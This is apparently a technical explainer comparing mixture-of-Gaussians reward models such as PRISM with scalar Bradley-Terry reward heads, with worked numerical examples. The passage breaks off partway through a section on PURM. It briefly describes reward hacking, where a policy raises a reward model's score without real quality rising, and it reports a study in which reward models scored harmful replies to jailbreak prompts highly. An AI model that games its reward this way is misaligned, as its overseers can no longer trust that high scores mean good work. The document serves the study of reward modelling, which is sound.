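# Mixture-of-Gaussians reward models compared with scalar Bradley-Terry reward heads

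## Scalar reward scores and what they leave out

A reward model scores a language model's responses so that developers can train the language model towards what people prefer. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful explanation, but most people can compare two and pick the better one. The standard reward model gives each response a single number. A mixture-of-Gaussians reward model instead gives each response a distribution made of several bell curves, each with its own mean and spread, which are meant to represent different ways of judging. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), who introduce one such model in *PRISM*, argue that a single number mixes up real disagreement between people with doubt about a judgement. They say this makes training brittle and encourages reward hacking, in which the reward model's score rises but real quality does not. Only part of this criticism holds up when checked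 with simple arithmetic.

### How developers train a score and use it

Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores each response, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model provides the reward that a game or simulator would provide in other kinds of reinforcement learning. Unlike a game's fixed rules, however, a reward model is estimated from data, so the optimiser can raise scores by exploiting errors in the estimate.

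The data consist of preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the one that an annotator preferred. To score a response, the developer runs the prompt and the response together through a language model, the backbone, and takes the vector of numbers that it holds at the last token. A small added layer, the scalar head, turns that vector into one number by a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

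Here x is the prompt, y the response, h the backbone's vector and w the learned weights.

Nobody asks annotators for the value of r, so the developer needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring A to B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = logistic(r(A) − r(B)), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

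Training then adjusts the weights to lower the negative log-likelihood, averaged over all preference pairs:

loss = −ln logistic(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the head scores A at 1.8 and B at 0.6. The gap is 1.2 and logistic(1.2) is 0.77, so the model predicts that A wins 77% of the time. The loss is 0.26 if the annotator chose A and 1.46 if the annotator chose B. Training on a label changes the gap in proportion to the probability the model gave the opposite label, so a label for A widens the gap in proportion to 0.23 and a label for B narrows it in proportion to 0.77. If many people label this pair and 77% of them choose A, these changes cancel and the gap stays at 1.2. The gap therefore settles at the log-odds of annotators choosing A, whatever their reasons.

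Adding 10 to both scores gives 11.8 and 10.6. The gap is still 1.2, so the prediction and the loss don't change. The same is true for any constant c, since (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B). Because annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt, c can also differ from prompt to prompt without changing any predictions. The comparisons therefore don't determine where zero lies, and a poem that scores 5 isn't necessarily a better answer to its prompt than tax advice that scores 2 is to its own. Doubling both scores, however, would widen the gap to 2.4 and raise the prediction to 92%.

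Statisticians had used the Bradley-Terry rule for decades before anyone applied it to language models. Bradley's review of the field, *Paired Comparisons*, names food technology, marketing research and sports competition as the main uses. Those settings have few items and many comparisons, as does Chatbot Arena, a public contest between language models. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) reports that Chatbot Arena ranked 130 models from more than 1.7 million comparisons. The paper contrasts this with the usual data for a reward model, in which each response appears in just one comparison. N responses then give N/2 comparisons, well short of the number (on the order of N log N) that theory requires for estimating N separate scores.

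A reward model does not estimate a separate score for each response. It uses the same weights w for all of them, so training on a comparison between two responses also affects the scores of others with similar vectors. This idea is old too. The entry on the *Bradley Terry model* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes a version by A. Springall in which the logarithm of an item's strength is a linear function of measured features. A scalar head on a frozen backbone has the same form. The drawback is that the score of an unfamiliar response depends entirely on its resemblance to responses in the training data.

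### Thurstone's Gaussian alternative

The logistic curve stands for an assumption about noise, and there is an older assumption to set beside it. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, supposed that each item sets off a "discriminal process" in the observer. This was his deliberately neutral name for whatever inner reaction lets a person tell better from worse. In his model the reaction to the same item varies from one occasion to the next. Give it a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, let A win whenever the draw for A exceeds an independent draw for B, and the preference probability becomes

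P(A over B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the area under the bell curve to the left of a point.

Sun and colleagues work out what each model assumes about human annotators. They suppose that every response has a fixed true value, and that each annotator adds a personal bias to it and chooses the response with the higher total. This gives the Bradley-Terry model if the difference between an annotator's two biases follows the standard logistic distribution, and Thurstone's model with one fixed spread if it follows a standard normal distribution. The two curves have similar shapes, but people came to favour the logistic one because it fits slightly better and the mathematics is easier.

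Thurstone's version is more useful when items differ in spread. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* describes three handwriting specimens, A, B and C. Each specimen's standard deviation is 1.5 times that of the one before, and its mean is higher by one standard deviation of the earlier specimen. Judges then prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, even though the distance from B to C is 1.5 times the distance from A to B. A scalar Bradley-Terry model has to represent the two distances as equal because the preference rates are equal and it has no second number for each item's spread.

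### Disagreement, indifference and missing data

Scalar reward scores alone cannot show whether annotators strongly disagree or have no preference. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a user requests a dark joke, and one response is funny but risky while the other is safe but dull. Half of the annotators firmly prefer the funny response, and half firmly prefer the safe one. For another request, the two responses are nearly identical, and every annotator picks at random. The vote splits evenly in both cases, so the gap between the two responses' scores is zero in both.

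When a prompt comes from a field absent from the training data, the scalar head still returns a score for each response. The scores might be nearly equal or far apart, and nothing about them shows that they are guesses.

*Label uncertainty*, which statisticians often call aleatoric uncertainty, is spread in human judgements that more data would not remove. *Model uncertainty*, often called epistemic, is uncertainty that comes from too little relevant training data. The disagreement over the joke and the indifference between the near-identical pair are both label uncertainty, since another million labels would still split 50/50. The prompt from the field missing from the training data produces model uncertainty, which suitable new labels would reduce.

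Zhou and colleagues draw a different distinction, which can mislead readers who know the usual terms. They separate "Subjective Preference", valid disagreement between qualified annotators with different priorities, from "Epistemic Uncertainty", low-conviction judgements caused by ambiguity or lack of expertise. But an ambiguous pair stays ambiguous however many people label it, so much of what they call epistemic is label uncertainty in the ordinary sense. They also expect the same quantity to be high on inputs from outside the training domain, which would be model uncertainty. An annotator's lack of knowledge is different from a reward model's lack of data, so one predicted variance may not track both.

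*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proposes a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each response. The spread is meant to capture the effect of *hidden context*, which is anything that affects the label but isn't given to the reward model as input, such as the annotator's identity, instructions or goal. The paper distinguishes this spread from uncertainty due to limited data, because it would remain even with infinite data.

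A 50% vote on one pair of responses doesn't show whether annotators are split into two camps or are mostly indifferent. Asking a hundred more people about the same pair gives the same 50% in either case. To tell the difference, an analyst has to ask the same annotators again, follow them across several comparisons, or look for comparisons whose preference rates are inconsistent with each other, which a scalar model can get wrong.

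### Three responses and two groups

Suppose 70% of annotators score three responses A, B and C as 4, 2 and 0, while the other 30% score them 0, 2 and 4. Within each group, choices follow Bradley-Terry exactly. The majority prefers A to B with probability logistic(2), or 88%, and the minority with probability 12%. The rate over the whole population is 0.7 × 88% + 0.3 × 12% = 65%. The figures for B against C are the same.

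A scalar model matches a 65% preference rate with a reward gap of 0.63. If it matches that rate for both A over B and B over C, the gap from A to C has to be 1.26, which gives a predicted rate of logistic(1.26), or 78%, for A over C. The true rate is 69%.

| Comparison | Majority (70%) | Minority (30%) | Everyone | Scalar model matched to A–B and B–C | Scalar model fitted to all three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
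| A over B | 88% | 12% | 65% | 65% | 62% |
| B over C | 88% | 12% | 65% | 65% | 62% |
| A over C | 98% | 2% | 69% | 78% | 73% |

The error arises because each group is already nearly certain of its preference. When the gap doubles from 2 to 4, the majority's rate rises only ten points, from 88% to 98%, and the minority's falls by the same amount. Weighted by group size, the population's rate rises four points. The scalar model treats the 65% as one typical person's weak preference, which has more room to strengthen, so it predicts a larger rise. Adding data on the missing pair does not fix this. When fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons, the scalar model gets each rate wrong by about three points.

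Replacing the logistic curve with Thurstone's doesn't help either if the spreads are equal, because it also predicts 78% for A over C. If each response has one bell curve and the spreads can vary, Thurstone's formula can reproduce all three rates, but only by giving A and C unequal spreads. Their spreads in this population are equal, since each scores 4 with one group and 0 with the other. A good fit to the rates is therefore weak evidence that a model captures the groups behind them.

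Zhou and colleagues say that a scalar model approximates a hypothetical "average annotator" who may belong to no coherent group, as happens in this example. Every annotator sees a difference of 2 between A and B, in one direction or the other, but the fitted model gives a difference of 0.63 or less, a mild preference that nobody in the population holds. The example also breaks one of the assumptions that Sun and colleagues found Bradley-Terry relies on, that the bias differences are independent draws from one distribution, because an annotator in this population who prefers C to B probably also prefers B to A.

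The scalar model still ranks the responses A, B, C, which matches the population's preference on every pair. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to pick out good responses needs only the right order, so any transformation of the rewards that preserves the order will do. That argument is sound for best-of-N sampling, in which a system draws N responses and keeps the one with the top score. It is weaker for reinforcement learning that averages rewards over many responses, because the size of a gap then determines how much of one kind of response the policy will give up to get another. Accuracy also depends only on order, so a test that counts how often a reward model picks the response people preferred would find no difference between the scalar model and the true description of these annotators.

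### MiCRo's lower bound

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, offer a general proof where the example above offers one case. MiCRo is a mixture of several scalar Bradley-Terry heads, and its developers motivate it with a theorem that any single Bradley-Terry model has an "irreducible error" when the population contains distinct groups. They assume K groups, each of which follows its own Bradley-Terry model and makes up at least a share ρ of the annotators for every prompt. The expected loss of any single Bradley-Terry model then satisfies

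loss ≥ 2ρK · E[ Var(m₁, …, m_K) ] + H

For a given prompt, m₁ is the first group's probability of preferring the first response to the second, averaged over pairs of responses from the language model. The other groups' averages are defined the same way. Var is the variance of these K averages, weighting the groups equally, and E is the mean over prompts. H is the average entropy of the labels within groups, which is the uncertainty that remains when each annotator's group is known. When the groups' preferences differ more, the variance and the bound both increase.

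The inequality is correct, but it does not show that a mixture would do better. The proof splits the loss into H plus a distance between each group's true preference rate and the model's prediction. It then bounds that distance from below by a squared difference, and uses the fact that the average squared distance from a set of numbers to any single point is at least their variance. The proof uses only one property of the Bradley-Terry model, which is that its prediction is the same for every annotator group. Every model that is not given the annotator's group has this property, including the exact mixture, with the right groups, shares and preferences, when its only inputs are the prompt and the two responses.

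Suppose A and B from the example are always shown in that order, with losses measured in natural-log units. There are two groups, ρ is 0.3, and the variance of 88% and 12% is 0.145, so the first term is 0.174. H is 0.365, which makes the bound 0.539. The true mixture and a scalar model with a score gap of 0.63 both predict 65% and have an expected loss of 0.646. With only two responses, a scalar model can match any average rate between 0% and 100% by adjusting the score gap, so it can always do as well as the best mixture. Both models incur the irreducible part of the loss, which is the entropy of the vote itself.

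Another problem is that the variance term is zero if the two responses are independent samples from the same language model, as Shen and colleagues describe them. Either response is then equally likely to come first, so every group's average probability of preferring the first to the second is exactly one half. The bound therefore reduces to H, however sharply the groups disagree about particular responses.

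The theorem measures how much it helps to know an annotator's group. Knowing each annotator's group could reduce the expected loss on A against B from 0.646 to 0.365, and a model that uses clues about the user's intent might achieve part of that reduction, which is the purpose of MiCRo's context-aware router. Without such clues, a mixture improves on a scalar model by much less. Averaged over the example's three pairs in equal numbers, the loss is about 0.636 for the true mixture and about 0.639 for the best scalar model. Noise in a modest test set could easily hide that gap of 0.0025.

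### Ranking by Borda count

So far the scalar model has had the order right and only the rates wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, Bradley-Terry training orders responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. The term comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates in the same way. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random from a finite set of responses, and a reward function that can give each response any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, so the theorem describes the ranking that the method aims for but doesn't establish how close a given model comes to it.

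This is because, when the loss is at its minimum, each response's predicted win rates against all the others have the same total as its actual win rates, leaving aside a small penalty on large scores. Raising a response's score raises its predicted total, so a higher score goes with a higher actual total. In the table above, the scalar model fitted to all three pairs gives A win rates of 62% and 73%, an average of 67%, which is also the average of A's true rates of 65% and 69%.

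Borda count can rank one response first even when a majority prefers another. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses D, E, F in that order, while 40% rank them E, F, D. D beats both E and F by 60% to 40%, so its average win rate is 60%. E loses to D but beats F on every ballot, for an average of 70%. A scalar model trained on these comparisons scores E highest and predicts that 58% of people prefer E to D, when the true figure is 40%. E scores above D only because F, which nobody ranks first, is among the options. Siththaranjan and colleagues note another known weakness of Borda count, which is that voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Annotators who want to steer the model can do the same.

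Whether this does harm depends on how responses ought to be ranked. One natural standard is expected utility, the average over annotators of how much each response is worth to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training gives the same ranking as expected utility when the noise from hidden context is independent and has the same distribution for every response, apart from some unusual distributions. Thurstone's model with equal spreads meets that condition. The two rankings can differ when a response matters far more to some people than to others. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the information is worth 10 to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 to everyone else. Its average worth is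 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, which is above zero, but a response that includes it loses 80% of comparisons with one that doesn't, so the trained chatbot leaves it out. They also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for the effect in real data, using HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators judged some of its comparisons on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, but a reward model trained on the mixture gets no information about which standard applied to each pair. The researchers trained three scalar models and tested them on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on harmlessness data scored the harmful response above the safe one in 3.7% of cases, but its accuracy at judging helpfulness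 was 49.5%, about chance. The model trained only on helpfulness data reached 72.6% accuracy on helpfulness but scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of cases. The model trained on both had 68.2% accuracy on helpfulness and scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of cases. These results come from scoring existing pairs, and no policy was trained on the scores, but they do show a scalar model compromising between two standards in a way that nobody chose and neither set of annotators was asked to decide.

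Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when each annotator picks the response worth more to them, no method can always recover the expected-utility ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Each choice shows which response the annotator prefers, but not by how much. This limit comes from the data, so it also applies to a mixture of Gaussians once its curves are reduced to a single ranking.

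## Building a reward head that outputs a mixture of Gaussians

PRISM, the mixture-of-Gaussians reward model of Zhou and colleagues, uses the same kind of backbone as a scalar reward model and changes only the layers on top. Those layers output eight Gaussians for each response, with weights for combining them. The layers are small and their formulas are short, but the spread of the resulting mixture is harder to interpret because comparisons between responses only partly determine it.

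### From one vector to eight bell curves

In the main experiments, Zhou and colleagues use GRM-Llama3.2-3B, an open reward model with about three billion parameters, as the backbone. They freeze it, so training changes only the new layers. Its developers had already trained it to score responses, so its vectors should hold much information about their quality. The vectors may hold less about the features on which people disagree, and the new head cannot recover information missing from them.

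Each bell curve belongs to one expert, which has its own mean and standard deviation for every response. Expert k's mean is a weighted sum, exactly as in a scalar head:

μₖ(x, y) = wₖ · h(x, y)

If all the experts started with the same weights, they would receive the same updates during training and stay identical. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by initializing the mean heads with orthogonal weight vectors.

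The standard deviation comes from another weighted sum of the same vector, which a logistic function squeezes into a fixed range:

σₖ(x, y) = 0.3 + (5.0 − 0.3) · logistic(zₖ), where zₖ = vₖ · h(x, y) + bₖ

When zₖ is 0, the standard deviation is 2.65, the middle of the range. It falls to 1 when zₖ is about −1.7 and to 0.5 when zₖ is about −3.1. The bounds are for numerical stability. Without them, an expert's standard deviation could shrink towards zero, making its predictions almost certain, or grow so large that the expert's means no longer mattered.

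The last layer is the router, which sets the weight of each expert from the prompt alone:

πₖ(x) = exp(uₖ · h(x)) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ · h(x))

Here h(x) is the backbone's vector at the last token of the prompt, which can include extra context such as a statement of what the user wants. This formula is the softmax, which makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum to 1. It doesn't use the response, so two responses to the same prompt always get the same weights. A Llama model processes text from left to right, so h(x) doesn't depend on the response that follows, and a single pass through the backbone can produce both h(x) and h(x, y).

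Zhou and colleagues use eight experts in their analysis and also test versions with four and twelve. All three versions beat a single Bradley-Terry head, but accuracy drops slightly with too many experts. They attribute this to the router becoming harder to train.

With K experts and a vector of d numbers, the mean heads have Kd weights, the standard deviation heads have Kd weights and K constants, and the router has Kd weights, for a total of 3Kd + K parameters. Llama 3.2 3B uses vectors of 3,072 numbers, so eight experts add 73,736 parameters. That is 24 times as many as a scalar head, but less than 0.003% of the backbone.

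### The density and its two sources of spread

To draw a score from the mixture, pick an expert at random using the router's weights, then draw from that expert's bell curve. The density of the resulting score r is

p(r | x, y) = Σₖ πₖ(x) · N(r; μₖ(x, y), σₖ(x, y)²)

where N(r; μ, σ²) is the height at r of a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ². The mean of the mixture is the weighted average of the experts' means:

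m(x, y) = Σₖ πₖ(x) · μₖ(x, y)

Its variance has two parts, by a standard result called the law of total variance:

variance = Σₖ πₖσₖ² + Σₖ πₖ(μₖ − m)²

The first sum is the average variance within experts, and the second is the spread between their means.

For example, a mixture might have two experts with weights 0.7 and 0.3. Expert 1 gives response A a mean of 1 and response B a mean of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. Expert 2 gives A a mean of −1 and B a mean of 1, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. For A, the mixture's mean is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. The variance within experts is 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.475, and the variance between them is 0.7 × 0.6² + 0.3 × 1.4² = 0.84.

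| Response | Expert 1 (weight 0.7) | Expert 2 (weight 0.3) | Mean | Variance within experts | Variance between experts | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | mean 1, s.d. 0.5 | mean −1, s.d. 1 | 0.4 | 0.475 | 0.84 | 1.315 |
| B | mean 0, s.d. 0.5 | mean 1, s.d. 1 | 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.21 | 0.685 |

The mixture means are only 0.1 apart, so a scalar summary makes A and B look almost equal, even though expert 1 scores A higher by 1 and expert 2 scores B higher by 2. A mixture can therefore distinguish a divisive dark joke, where the experts' gaps are large and have opposite signs, from a pair of near-identical answers, where the gaps are all close to zero.

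A's density has a tall peak near 1 and a low one near −1, with a shallow dip between them. B's has a single peak near 0 and a long tail to the right, so two experts don't always produce two peaks. When the experts have equal weights and equal standard deviations, the density has two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart.

Zhou and colleagues use the experts' means to represent subjective preference and their variances to represent what they call epistemic uncertainty. On that reading, A's variance consists of 0.84 from disagreement and 0.475 from low conviction. If the router's weights are shares of the population, the 0.84 measures disagreement between people. But Zhou and colleagues describe the weights as each expert's relevance to the input, in which case part of the 0.84 is doubt about which standard this user wants.

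The variance between experts can also change without changing any prediction in PRISM's first training stage, which fits the experts, because each comparison in that stage uses the same expert for both responses. For example, adding 2 to both of expert 2's means raises them to 1 for A and 3 for B. Expert 2 still scores B 2 points higher, and the mixture means are still 0.1 apart, but the variance between experts falls from 0.84 to 0 for A and rises from 0.21 to 1.89 for B. The mean heads have no constant term to shift directly, but any feature of the vector that two responses share, such as the topic of the prompt, can have the same effect. The second stage trains only the router, so it doesn't change the experts' means. Pairwise labels therefore don't establish that A is the more contested response, even when the model fits them perfectly.

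### Other heads a builder could choose

The simplest distributional head outputs a single Gaussian, which can represent one symmetric peak of any width. A Gaussian with A's mean and total variance would peak at 0.4, between the two experts' means, and would give an 11% chance of a score below −1, compared with 15% under the mixture. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) classifies distributional preference learning (Siththaranjan and colleagues) and URM, an "uncertainty-aware reward model", as single-Gaussian models. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also lists distributional preference learning among categorical models, which spread probability over a set of score ranges and can have several peaks.

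Fang and colleagues use one linear layer for the mean and another for the variance, with a softplus function, ln(1 + exp(z)), to keep the variance positive. They prove that pairwise labels alone cannot fully determine the mean or the variance. Adding the same constant to every mean does not change the preferences that Thurstone's formula predicts, as with scalar scores, and neither does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. For example, means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 0.5 predict the same choices as means of 2 and 0 with standard deviations of 1.

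To determine both the mean and the standard deviation of a response's reward, Fang and colleagues label each response by whether it clears two quality thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response has a 93% chance of clearing the lower and a 31% chance of clearing the higher. On a standard normal curve, those chances correspond to 1.5 and −0.5. The standard deviation is then (1 − (−1)) / (1.5 − (−0.5)) = 1, and the mean is −1 + 1.5 × 1 = 0.5. Existing datasets rarely include such labels, so Fang and colleagues create them by applying cut-offs to scores from another reward model or from a human or language-model judge. If the scores come from one fixed model, the labels contain no disagreement between people, and the variance learned from them may partly reflect how hard that model's scores are to predict.

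A penalty can also stabilize the scale. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025), which trains a system to suggest queries to chatbot users, adds a term to its Gaussian model's loss that encourages standard deviations close to 1. PRISM instead sets hard limits on the standard deviations, and its first training loss also includes logistic noise of a fixed size, which provides a reference for their scale. Neither method fixes the zero point of each expert. Fang and colleagues' thresholds could help, but two thresholds give only two equations per response, and a two-expert mixture has four unknowns (two means and two standard deviations) even when the weights are known.

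QRM, a quantile regression model, predicts a fixed set of quantiles, the scores below which given shares of the distribution fall. Quantiles bunch together around each peak, so a fine enough grid can show several peaks. Wang and colleagues say that fixed families like this one cannot represent several peaks, but that is true only of the single Gaussian. A coarse grid does miss detail. The lowest four of A's nine deciles are −1.43, −0.57, 0.18 and 0.52, and the gaps between them shrink steadily, so they don't reveal the low peak near −1. Wang and colleagues also say that the predicted quantiles can cross, for example with the 60% quantile below the 50% one, and that the tails are unstable. They list QRM among the models trained on ArmoRM's data, which consists of numerical ratings for attributes such as helpfulness and coherence, so QRM in that form needs more than pairwise labels.

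The Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model (OPRM), from *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), adds no head at all. It prompts a language model to grade a response and takes the probabilities that the model's ordinary output layer gives to each grade on a fixed, ordered list. These can form any shape the list allows, including two separate peaks. The probability that the chosen response wins is the total probability of all combinations in which its grade is higher:

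P(chosen over rejected) = Σₛ P(chosen gets s) · P(rejected gets less than s)

It can be trained on pairwise labels alone, and optional labels of good, normal or bad anchor the grades to absolute quality. One drawback is that the formula counts ties for neither side, and ordinary preference pairs don't record ties. If two responses each have half their probability on the same low grade and half on the same high grade, the formula gives each a 25% chance of winning and leaves 50% to ties.

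MiCRo, the mixture of scalar heads from Shen and colleagues, is the model most similar to PRISM. It uses the same frozen backbone and also averages over experts with a router, but each expert outputs a single number. Its score distribution is therefore a set of spikes, one per head, and all of its variance is between experts. The Bradley-Terry rule gives each head a fixed amount of noise in people's choices, whereas PRISM lets that amount vary with the expert and the response. Both systems train their experts on ordinary preference pairs and their routers on a smaller set with added context. MiCRo's router needs 50 of these examples per attribute. It has a layer of 128 units, which takes about 393,000 weights if its input is a vector of 3,072 numbers, over five times as many parameters as PRISM adds in total.

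Wang and colleagues' own diffusion reward model (DRM) makes the fewest assumptions about the shape of the reward distribution and can in principle approximate any continuous distribution. Its head is a small transformer with about 12 million parameters. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in ten steps, guided by the backbone's vector, to produce a score. Repeating this 32 times gives a sample of scores for estimating the mean, variance or other statistics.

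Two choices affect the shapes of the distributions that the head produces. First, Wang and colleagues sample with guidance, which amplifies the effect of the response's vector at each step. A guidance strength of 1 would sample from the distribution that the head learned, but they use 7 because it gave the best accuracy, so the samples may have a different shape. Second, one version trains on real scores from attribute ratings, but pairwise data has no scores, so the version for that data gives every chosen response a target of 0.5 and every rejected one a target of −0.5. A type of response that wins half its comparisons would therefore have targets at two separate values, even if every annotator were indifferent.

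Wang and colleagues timed three of these systems on 256 examples, one at a time. A scalar model took 39.0 milliseconds per response, QRM took 48.1 and the diffusion model took 63.6. Reducing the diffusion model to five steps cut its time to 53.8 milliseconds. QRM computes its quantiles in one pass through a small network, so much of its extra time probably has other causes, such as differences between the backbones or their software. Zhou and colleagues report no timings for PRISM, but computing 24 weighted sums should take negligible time compared with a pass through three billion parameters.

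| Head | Shapes it can represent | Labels it needs | Cost to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian (distributional preference learning, URM) | One symmetric peak | Pairs, plus coarse quality labels to fix the zero point and scale | One backbone pass and a second small output |
| Fixed quantiles (QRM) | Any shape, as finely as the grid allows | Numerical ratings | One pass; 1.23 times the scalar model's time |
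| Ordered grades (OPRM) | Any shape over a fixed list of grades | Pairs; good, normal or bad labels optional | One pass, with no added layer |
| Several scalar heads (MiCRo) | One spike per head | Pairs, some with context for the router | One pass and a small router |
| Diffusion (DRM) | Any continuous shape in principle | Numerical ratings, or pairs with invented scores | One pass and ten denoising steps; 1.63 times the scalar model's time |
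| Mixture of Gaussians (PRISM) | Several peaks of different widths, or a skewed peak | Pairs, some with context for the router | One pass and 24 weighted sums |

### When a mixture is worth its extra parts

A builder who plans to use only the mixture's mean should first check whether prompts contain clues about which standard applies. The mean is more flexible than a scalar head only if the router can use such clues to vary the weights. If the weights were the same for every prompt, the mean would be Σₖ πₖ(wₖ · h) = (Σₖ πₖwₖ) · h, which is a single weight vector multiplied by h, so a scalar head could produce exactly the same scores. Even when the clues exist, several scalar heads with a router can use them without any standard deviations.

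A mixture is also useful only if people disagree in ways that a single Gaussian would misrepresent. Wang and colleagues looked for such disagreement in HelpSteer2, a dataset in which several annotators rate each response from 0 to 4. The helpfulness ratings formed separated clusters for 28% of responses and included both low and high ratings for 24%. But with only a handful of ratings per response, gaps also arise by chance when all the ratings come from one broad distribution. The need for a mixture also depends on what annotators are judging. In MultiPref, a dataset with several judgements per pair, annotators fully agreed on harmlessness for 87% of examples but took opposite sides on overall quality for 46%.

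Spread matters if the system is meant to avoid risky responses. Wang and colleagues rank responses by the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations, which penalises uncertain scores. Under this rule A scores 0.40 − 0.4 × 1.15 = −0.06 and B scores 0.30 − 0.4 × 0.83 = −0.03, so B ranks above A despite its lower mean. A single Gaussian for each response with the same mean and variance would give the same ranking, so this rule is no reason to build a mixture. The ranking also depends on where each expert's zero point is set. After the shift of 2 in expert 2's means, A scores 0.72 and B scores 0.28, so A wins clearly although no expert's preference has changed.

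Experts link the scores of different responses, which most other heads don't do. Suppose half of annotators score two responses 4 and 5, and the other half score them 0 and 1. Everyone scores the second response 1 point higher, so under the Bradley-Terry rule it wins 73% of the time. A head that outputs a separate distribution for each response has the right scores but doesn't record which ones come from the same people. If it draws the scores independently, it sometimes compares a 4 from one group with a 1 from the other, and its prediction drops to 63%. MiCRo and PRISM can both keep the link by using the same expert to score both responses.

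The case for Gaussian experts over scalar ones is strongest when the system will respond differently to disagreement between experts and to the spread within each expert. For example, it might ask the user what they want when the experts disagree, and send the response to a human reviewer when every expert's spread is wide. This requires splitting the variance accurately between the two sources, but even direct observations of scores would only weakly determine the split. A single Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 looks almost the same as an equal mixture of two Gaussians with means −0.5 and 0.5 and variance 0.75 each. Their densities at 0 are 0.399 and 0.390, but disagreement accounts for a quarter of the variance in the mixture and none in the single Gaussian.

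## Fitting the Gaussian experts from pairwise preferences

PRISM's first training stage fits the means and standard deviations of the eight experts to preference pairs and leaves the router for later. In an example pair from Zhou and colleagues, two questions about the nutrients that animals need have dataset scores of 4.0 and 3.75, but the loss uses only their order. Training therefore needs a formula for the probability that one response beats another when each response's score follows a Gaussian distribution. The formula should also be quick to compute, because training applies it to every expert on every pair.

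### From two bell curves to a preference probability

Take one expert and one preference pair. The expert gives the chosen response a mean μ(c) and a standard deviation σ(c), and gives the rejected response μ(r) and σ(r). If the two scores vary independently, their difference also has a normal distribution, with mean Δ and variance s²:

Δ = μ(c) − μ(r) and s² = σ(c)² + σ(r)²

Anything that shifts both scores equally, such as an annotator's mood, cancels out of the difference. The standard deviations can therefore reflect only variation that the two responses don't share.

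Zhou and colleagues keep the Bradley-Terry rule for turning a score difference into a choice, and average it over all the differences that the expert allows:

P = ∫ logistic(t) · N(t; Δ, s²) dt

This integral has no closed form, so they use an approximation that they credit to the physicist David MacKay:

P ≈ logistic(Δ / S), where S = √(1 + (π/8) · s²)

The approximation first replaces logistic(t) with Φ(t · √(π/8)), a cumulative normal curve scaled to have the same slope at zero, 1/4. The average of this curve over the normal distribution is exactly Φ(√(π/8) · Δ / S). Replacing Φ with the logistic curve again gives logistic(Δ / S). The errors from the two replacements largely cancel. For a mean gap of 1, the result is within half a percentage point of the true integral when both standard deviations are 0.3, 1 or 5.

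Zhou and colleagues cite MacKay's *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), which is about fitting curves to noisy data. The formula is better known from his paper on classifiers from the same year, *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks*. MacKay calculated the variance separately, from how tightly the training data constrained the classifier's weights, so it measured model uncertainty. PRISM's variance is an ordinary output of the head, fitted to the same labels as the mean, and using MacKay's formula doesn't make it a measure of model uncertainty.

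An alternative is Thurstone's rule, also known as the probit form, in which the response with the higher draw always wins. The probability is then exactly Φ(Δ / s), and no approximation is necessary. The two rules give different predictions for a mean gap of 1:

| Standard deviation of both responses | Divisor S | MacKay's approximation | Probit form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 72% | 99% |
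| 1 | 1.34 | 68% | 76% |
| 5 | 4.54 | 55% | 56% |

The Bradley-Terry and probit forms differ most when the standard deviations are small. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, choices are noisy even when the scores are certain, so the first column of predictions can never rise above logistic(1), or 73%. In the probit form, the only noise comes from the spread of the scores.

PRISM fits its experts with the logistic rule in the first stage and scores pairs with the probit form in the second. An expert whose means for two responses differ by 1, with standard deviations of 0.3, therefore gives the higher-mean response a 72% chance of being preferred in the first stage and 99% in the second. The second stage trains only the router, so the experts are not refitted to the probit form.

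### PURM's likelihood for a single Gaussian

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, start from the same integral. Their model, PURM, gives each response a single Gaussian, and its two heads output the mean and the logarithm of the standard deviation. The logarithm keeps the standard deviation positive without setting any upper or lower limit. They estimate the integral by sampling:

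P ≈ average of logistic(Δ + s · ε), where each ε is a draw from a standard normal distribution

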